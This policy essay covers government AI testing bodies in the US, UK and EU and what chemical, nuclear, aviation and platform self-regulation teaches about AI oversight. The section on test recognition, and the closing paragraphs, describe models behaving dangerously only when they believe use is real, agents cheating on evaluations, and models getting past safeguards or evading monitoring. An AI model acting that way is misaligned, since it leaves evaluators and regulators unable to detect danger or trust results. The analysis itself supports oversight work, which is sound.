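Government testers don't depend on developers for fees, which removes one source of pressure. The American body, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) to match Trump's preferred term. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) calls it tiny and puts its funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. If each employee costs $250,000 a year, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

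On paper, the Commerce Department's AI center has quite good access to frontier models. In May it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which build on earlier partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic. The government can evaluate models before and after their public release, according to CIO Dive. The testing can take place in classified environments, as Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports, so testers can work with secret information about weapons.

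But the agreements are voluntary, and CAISI can't delay a release. The June executive order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). If CAISI found that a model could help someone make a nerve agent, it could warn the developer and other agencies. The administration might then use export controls, as it did against two Anthropic models in June, but CAISI wouldn't make that decision.

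ABC News reports that CAISSI has also stopped publishing its research and that Congress began asking why in August. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page does feature an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. In late 2024, by contrast, the centre's predecessor and the British institute published joint results for models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Assessments of Chinese models are useful, but they don't help Americans judge the models most of them use.

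CAISSI's independence from the administration is also in doubt. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute now runs it as acting director. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and work under Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Critics told the Associated Press they feared the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could happen, and if the centre gained money but couldn't publish its findings, it would be more useful to the White House than to the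 public.

CAISI's official duties also conflict. It is supposed to find dangers in American models, act as industry's main contact in government, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. An official who has argued to a foreign government that a company's models need no extra rules may be slow to publish evidence that such rules are needed.

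The UK's AI Security Institute is much better funded and staffed. According to an Associated Press comparison, its budget is about $80 million a year, and in 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all signed non-binding agreements with the British government that year that included work with the institute. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 describes tests of more than 30 models and reports weaknesses in the safeguards of every system tested. It also reports improvement. The institute's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a general way around one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later.

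The public needs findings like this from outside testers, because they show both the progress and the remaining fault. But the British institute isn't a regulator. It depends on companies for access and takes no responsibility for their release decisions, so it can't delay a launch either. The European Commission has more formal power, since the AI Act lets it require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model.

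### When a model recognises the test

Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, as Bengio and colleagues describe. This is a problem for all these assessors, including the developers' own, because it can greatly increase the number of trials needed to detect dangerous behaviour. Suppose a model behaves dangerously in 1% of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it never recognised tests, an evaluator would need 299 trials for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. If it recognised 95% of tests, the behaviour would appear in only 0.05% of trials, and the evaluator would need 5,990.

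Test results can also make a model look more capable than it is, as when an agent finds the answers to a hacking test online. CAISI has published research on agents that cheat in evaluations. An assessor therefore can't assume that a model is more dangerous than its score suggests.

Developers can compare test results with what their models do for millions of customers, and they can examine a model's internal activity for signs that it has recognised a test. Outside evaluators could do the same if developers gave them access to the model's internals and shared records of real use with personal details removed. Evaluators who can only chat with a model should trust a clean result much less than they could a few years ago. Testing after release, which CAISSI's agreements allow, also becomes more valuable, but it comes too late to prevent harm that can happen within a day.

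### Is the skill only inside the companies?

A developer's staff know their model best, and they can usually earn more than a government would pay them. On some questions, such as why a safeguard failed halfway through training, outsiders may never know as much as the staff do.

But for several of the most serious dangers, the important knowledge comes from fields outside AI. Government specialists can check a model's advice on nuclear weapons against the real designs, which are secret, but a developer's engineers can't. The British institute has also repeatedly found weaknesses that remained after developers' own testing. And in 2026, outside researchers with deep access to OpenAI found gaps in its internal monitoring, even though OpenAI's staff surely knew the company's systems better than the researchers did. OpenAI then widened the monitoring.

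These cases are limited evidence because people hear about the faults outsiders find but not the ones they miss, and because the companies chose to let these outsiders in. A hostile company under a legal duty to cooperate might provide the minimum access and explain nothing. Skill was also not always lacking, since two OpenAI employees had already warned executives about monitoring before the Hugging Face attack. An outside assessor who could publish the warning or delay a release would have been harder to dismiss.

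Outsiders can show that a model is unsafe much more easily than they can show that it is safe. One successful attack proves that a filter can fail, but a filter that just misses its target still has a 5% chance of stopping 598 attacks in a row. Developers have the same problem, so a law that required an outside body to certify models as safe would demand something that neither can do. A more realistic law would give the body enough access and time to look for serious faults, and delay the release until the developer had fixed any it found. A centre with $10 million a year could do this for a few models at most, but Congress could raise its budget.

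## What self-regulation achieved in other industries

AI companies have been making safety promises for only a few years, but chemical companies, nuclear operators and aircraft makers have checked their own safety for decades. Researchers have studied some of these schemes closely enough to test two claims people make about AI: that self-regulation works under the right conditions, and that it delays legislation.

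### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most Americans didn't distinguish between chemical companies, and between 1980 and 1990 the share with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt.

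The programme's codes listed more than 100 practices but did not require any particular results. One code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but let each company decide how much to reduce, so a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies also graded their own progress. A member of the association's board described this approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association expelled no company for poor performance in the programme's first decade.

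King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the toxic emissions reports that American plants must file with the government. Their data covered 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies took part in the programme in 1990, and 160 by 1996.

They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of the same size in the same line of business. Otherwise a well-run maker of synthetic fibres would have looked worse than a badly run supplier of industrial gases, because making fibres is dirtier.

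Members initially polluted more for their size and sector than non-members, and they improved more slowly afterwards. When King and Lenox used a stricter method that compares each company with its own past, the difference in progress was no longer significant, so they were cautious about blaming the programme for it. Neither method showed any benefit from membership. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, which would have made them look more polluting.

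The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so the association could have pointed to large reductions by its members. Only the comparison with non-members shows that Responsible Care probably didn't cause those reductions. The scores for AI companies' promises don't include such a comparison.

The programme does seem to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) found that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others, and that this harm shrank after the industry set up the programme. Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* reports King's worry that such schemes may gain "undue credence", since investors worried less even though members had not cut their pollution.

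The evidence on accidents is more favourable. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that taking part prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, estimated a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain, but both methods estimated a reduction.

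One possible explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and stops production, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from ordinary emissions. Companies would then have used the programme mainly to learn how to prevent the harms that cost them money. By the same logic, an AI company would work harder to stop its model from deleting a customer's files than to stop it from helping a stranger grow a virus.

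From 2005 the association required its members to be certified by an outside auditor. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. Certification may have had an effect too small for these studies to detect, but it clearly didn't make the programme much more effective.

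Part of the reason may be that the auditors certify a company's management system, so a plant with excellent procedures can pass despite high emissions. The auditors in the 2026 Accord will also assess controls. In the Gujarat experiment, where pollution did fall, auditors measured chimney emissions. An AI auditor who tries to get dangerous instructions out of a model is closer to the Gujarat auditors than one who reads the company's testing policy.

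### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December the American utilities that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect one another's plants. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), the standard account of the institute, treats it as a surprising success.

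The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described in 2011 how the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspected nuclear plants, because the commission was considering a similar body for oil companies. Each team had about 20 people. A third were permanent INPO staff, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks at the site and up to two more writing and reviewing their report. INPO inspected all 66 nuclear sites every two years.

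Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the chief executives of the 26 utilities and told them every site's grade, from 1 to 5. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and a 5 led to a shutdown. One chief executive said the meeting got the top of the industry "focused on the poor performer". Executives with stronger plants sometimes lent staff to weaker ones.

Nuclear utilities supported INPO because another meltdown at any plant might have turned the public and the government against all of them, which is why Rees titled his book *Hostages of Each Other*. Suppose a badly run plant has a 1% chance of an accident each year, and an accident would cost every other utility $500 million in new rules and lost output. The plant then costs each of the others an average of $5 million a year, and inspections that halve the risk save each of them $2.5 million a year.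 INPO's budget was $99 million in 2010, or about $3.8 million per utility, so halving the risk at two such plants would have paid for it.

The utilities also shared some legal liability. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident causes more damage than the responsible plant's insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute. Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, calls this a "suicide pact" and credits it with INPO's creation. That probably overstates its role, because in 1979 the contribution was at most $5 million per reactor. Congress raised the limit to $63 million in 1988, so the liability was a much stronger reason for utilities to keep INPO than to create it.

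The industry's mutual insurer, which covers damage to the plants themselves, strengthened these incentives by charging lower premiums for sites with INPO's top grades. A utility that left INPO would also have risked losing its coverage. Membership was therefore compulsory in practice, though not by law as FINRA membership is for stockbrokers.

Strong utilities also lost little business by helping weak ones. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, note that government regulation had reduced economic competition in the industry. They add that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which could close a plant, stood behind the institute as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

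INPO needed the NRC at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant. From December 1984, INPO inspectors reported pervasive safety problems there, including employees asleep on the job. The company's answers didn't satisfy them, and more inspections and letters followed. More than two years of pressure from other utilities failed to fix the plant, and in 1987 the NRC ordered it to shut down. An industry panel that INPO convened then condemned the company's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. The episode gave INPO much more influence.

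The nuclear industry's safety record improved a great deal over three decades. Emergency reactor shutdowns became much rarer, and according to the National Commission, radiation accident rates fell to a sixth of their 1980s level. But it is hard to tell how much of this was due to INPO, because every utility joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has also questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

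INPO kept its grades secret from the public. Ellis, a former head of the institute, lists confidentiality among the reasons it worked, because plant staff could admit mistakes to inspectors. King, however, considers transparency a condition for successful self-regulation. INPO could probably do without public disclosure because it told the NRC about serious problems at particular plants. An AI scheme that kept its findings from both the public and any regulator would lack that protection.

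### Boeing and the 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. Both times, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that aircraft are safe, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work on its behalf. At Boeing, roughly 1,500 employees did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best, so the arrangement made sense in principle, but since 2009 Boeing had chosen these employees itself, and they reported to Boeing managers.

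Boeing first told the FAA that MCAS could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. After flight tests it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and many of the FAA's engineers didn't learn of the change. A House committee that investigated the crashes reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an erroneous MCAS activation in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, and the company didn't give the FAA the test result.

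Boeing had a financial reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS, the flight-control software on its 737 MAX, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training before flying the plane. In a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA, 39% reported potential undue pressure. In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the people a manufacturer chooses for this work.

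The FAA had the legal power to refuse to certify the aircraft, but it lacked the information showing that it should. The people who had that information worked for Boeing. An AI agency that could block a release but relied on the developer's own summary of its tests would be in the same position.

The National Commission gives a similar example from finance. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Banks such as Bear Stearns badly misjudged their exposure to a fall in house prices, and in 2008 the SEC's chairman ended the programme and called it "fundamentally flawed".

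### The EU's code on disinformation

Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed the EU's first Code of Practice on Disinformation in October 2018. Their promises included acting against fake accounts and making political advertising more transparent. When the European Commission reviewed the code in 2020, it criticised the lack of shared definitions and of indicators that would show whether the companies' efforts worked. A much more detailed version followed in 2022, with 44 commitments and 128 measures.

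The EU was meanwhile writing the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks such as threats to elections. Since July 2025 the code has been a formal code of conduct under that act. Platforms can still refuse to sign, but signing the code and keeping its commitments is a recognised way to reduce these risks, and a signatory's yearly independent audit covers the code. A platform that breaks the act can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

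Twitter left the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation in May 2023, before the code could have any legal effect. The company, now called X, still had to obey the Digital Services Act, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined it €120 million, partly over its advertising archive and researchers' access to its data. The code also covers both subjects, so a law can limit what a company gains by abandoning a voluntary commitment.

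Other companies stayed but promised less. In January 2025, months before the code gained its legal role, Google told the Commission that it would not add fact-checking to search results or YouTube and would withdraw from the code's commitments on it. Critics of laws like S.B. 53 predict that companies will do this when a law starts to enforce their promises. But the law may not have been the main reason, because American politics had turned against fact-checking, and Meta ended its programme in the United States that same month.

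The voluntary code doesn't seem to have prevented legislation here. The Commission proposed the Digital Services Act about two years after companies signed the first version, and used the code's weaknesses to argue for binding rules. The process still took almost seven years. The EU moved faster with general-purpose AI models, partly because it passed the law before writing the code.

### Does private action delay the law?

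A voluntary plan probably delayed regulation of coal ash in the United States. According to the National Commission, electricity companies opposed regulation of the toxic ash from their power plants and offered the plan instead, and the Environmental Protection Agency backed off. In 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The agency might have done nothing even without the plan, though, since the proposed rules already faced strong political opposition.

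Experiments can separate these causes better. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested whether companies' voluntary efforts reduce support for environmental laws. Companies may do more than the law requires to signal that they are solving a problem themselves and that stricter regulation is unnecessary (Stanford GSB, 2019). The researchers told voters, environmental activists and government officials about such efforts, then measured how much regulation each group wanted.

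Malhotra and colleagues found that fairly modest voluntary programmes reduced support for strict regulation in all three groups, but only when nearly every company in the industry joined. An industry that wants to avoid a law would therefore do better to get every company to sign a weak promise than to have a few companies make a strong one.

The 2026 Accord fits this pattern uncomfortably well. It has no penalties and covers most of the best-known American developers, though Microsoft and Amazon haven't signed. A voter who saw six chief executives at the White House might easily conclude that the whole industry had agreed to act responsibly. But the experiments concerned environmental rules and measured opinions, which only partly determine what Congress does. Senate Democrats are still debating AI legislation two months after the signing.

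A delay can also be worth accepting. Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, built a mathematical model in which the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. A simpler calculation shows how the trade-off works. Suppose a voluntary scheme would prevent $30 million of harm a year, and a law that prevents $80 million a year would otherwise arrive in two years. If the scheme delays the law by *d* years, its net benefit in millions of dollars is

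30 × 2 − (80 − 30) × *d*.

The scheme is worth having if it delays the law by less than 1.2 years. If it prevented only $10 million in harm a year, the limit would be about three and a half months. Voluntary rules therefore make sense as a temporary measure only if they are fairly effective, the delay is short, or both.

Regulators affect whether companies keep their promises to police themselves. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act, some of which had made such a promise. Sites were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of punishment, perhaps because they only wanted to make the threat go away.

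Sites with a poor record of obeying the law were less likely to keep their promises, so self-regulation worked worst where the public most needed it. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace traditional enforcement. In *Virtue or Else*, Ruvinsky summarises the research as showing that regulators' "watchful eyes" did more than the threat of penalties, although penalties matter too.

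If a government responds to voluntary promises by sending fewer inspectors, it removes one of the main reasons companies keep those promises. This is a serious weakness in using the Accord as a substitute for law. Its signatories joined without an explicit threat of punishment, which Short and Toffel's findings suggest is a good sign, but no federal regulator is responsible for monitoring what they do next.

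### How AI companies compare

Successful self-regulation schemes usually have someone outside the industry who can punish members that misbehave. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King's essay for the Tuck School of Business, says that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, partly because antitrust law can stop competitors from punishing each other. The European Commission could play this role for AI, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does for nuclear power, because it can restrict or withdraw a model. American states' fines are too small for this, and the federal government has export controls but no published safety standard that a developer could follow to avoid them.

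The inspectors must also know as much as the people they inspect. INPO managed this by paying industry salaries and borrowing staff, with a yearly budget about ten times what CAISSI has today. Money would help AI inspectors too, but they have a harder job. Nuclear plants use a small number of known designs, so INPO could return to each plant every two years. An AI developer may release half a dozen models in that time. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* warns that fast progress keeps changing what must be tested before release, and that people disagree more about what an AI test should measure than about when an aircraft is airworthy.

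Borrowing inspectors from competitors would also be riskier. When the National Commission considered an INPO for oil, the head of the federal offshore drilling agency warned that companies might not want to reveal proprietary technology to one another. AI developers have even more reason to worry, because a visiting engineer could take a training method worth billions of dollars. A standards authority could instead hire permanent inspectors and restrict where they work next, though it would lose some of the learning that INPO gained by sending engineers to other companies' plants.

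AI companies depend on each other's safety only to a limited extent. A disaster with one company's model could bring strict laws for all of them, and there are few enough large developers that each can watch the others. But they compete for the same customers, which nuclear utilities mostly did not. When one developer has an accident, the others may gain business, and helping a careless rival improve might help it release its next model sooner.

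Shared liability could change that. Suppose six developers had to split the cost of any $12 billion accident equally, whoever caused it. Each would owe $2 billion, so a rival with a 1% annual chance of such an accident would cost each of the others $20 million a year on average. They would have good reason to send inspectors. But they might also tolerate a little more risk, since the others would pay five-sixths of the damage from their own accidents. An insurer would therefore have to charge careless members more.

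*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes that legislators require the major AI developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer that they own together, and ban pure captives, which are insurers that a single company sets up to insure itself. Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business and so has an interest in the idea, but the nuclear industry's experience supports it. The main difficulty is setting the premium. Nuclear insurers could use INPO's grades, but there is no comparable grade for the chance that a model helps to start a pandemic.

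Other industries could also count their failures. Chemical plants release waste every day, and reactors once had frequent emergency shutdowns, so researchers and inspectors could see whether safety was improving long before a disaster. Smaller accidents may not precede an AI catastrophe, but some AI failures already resemble emergency shutdowns. Developers could report how often their models leave a test environment, get past a safeguard or evade monitoring, along with how many tests they ran. If one company's rate stayed high while its competitors' fell, a regulator, an insurer or the other companies would know which company to examine first.
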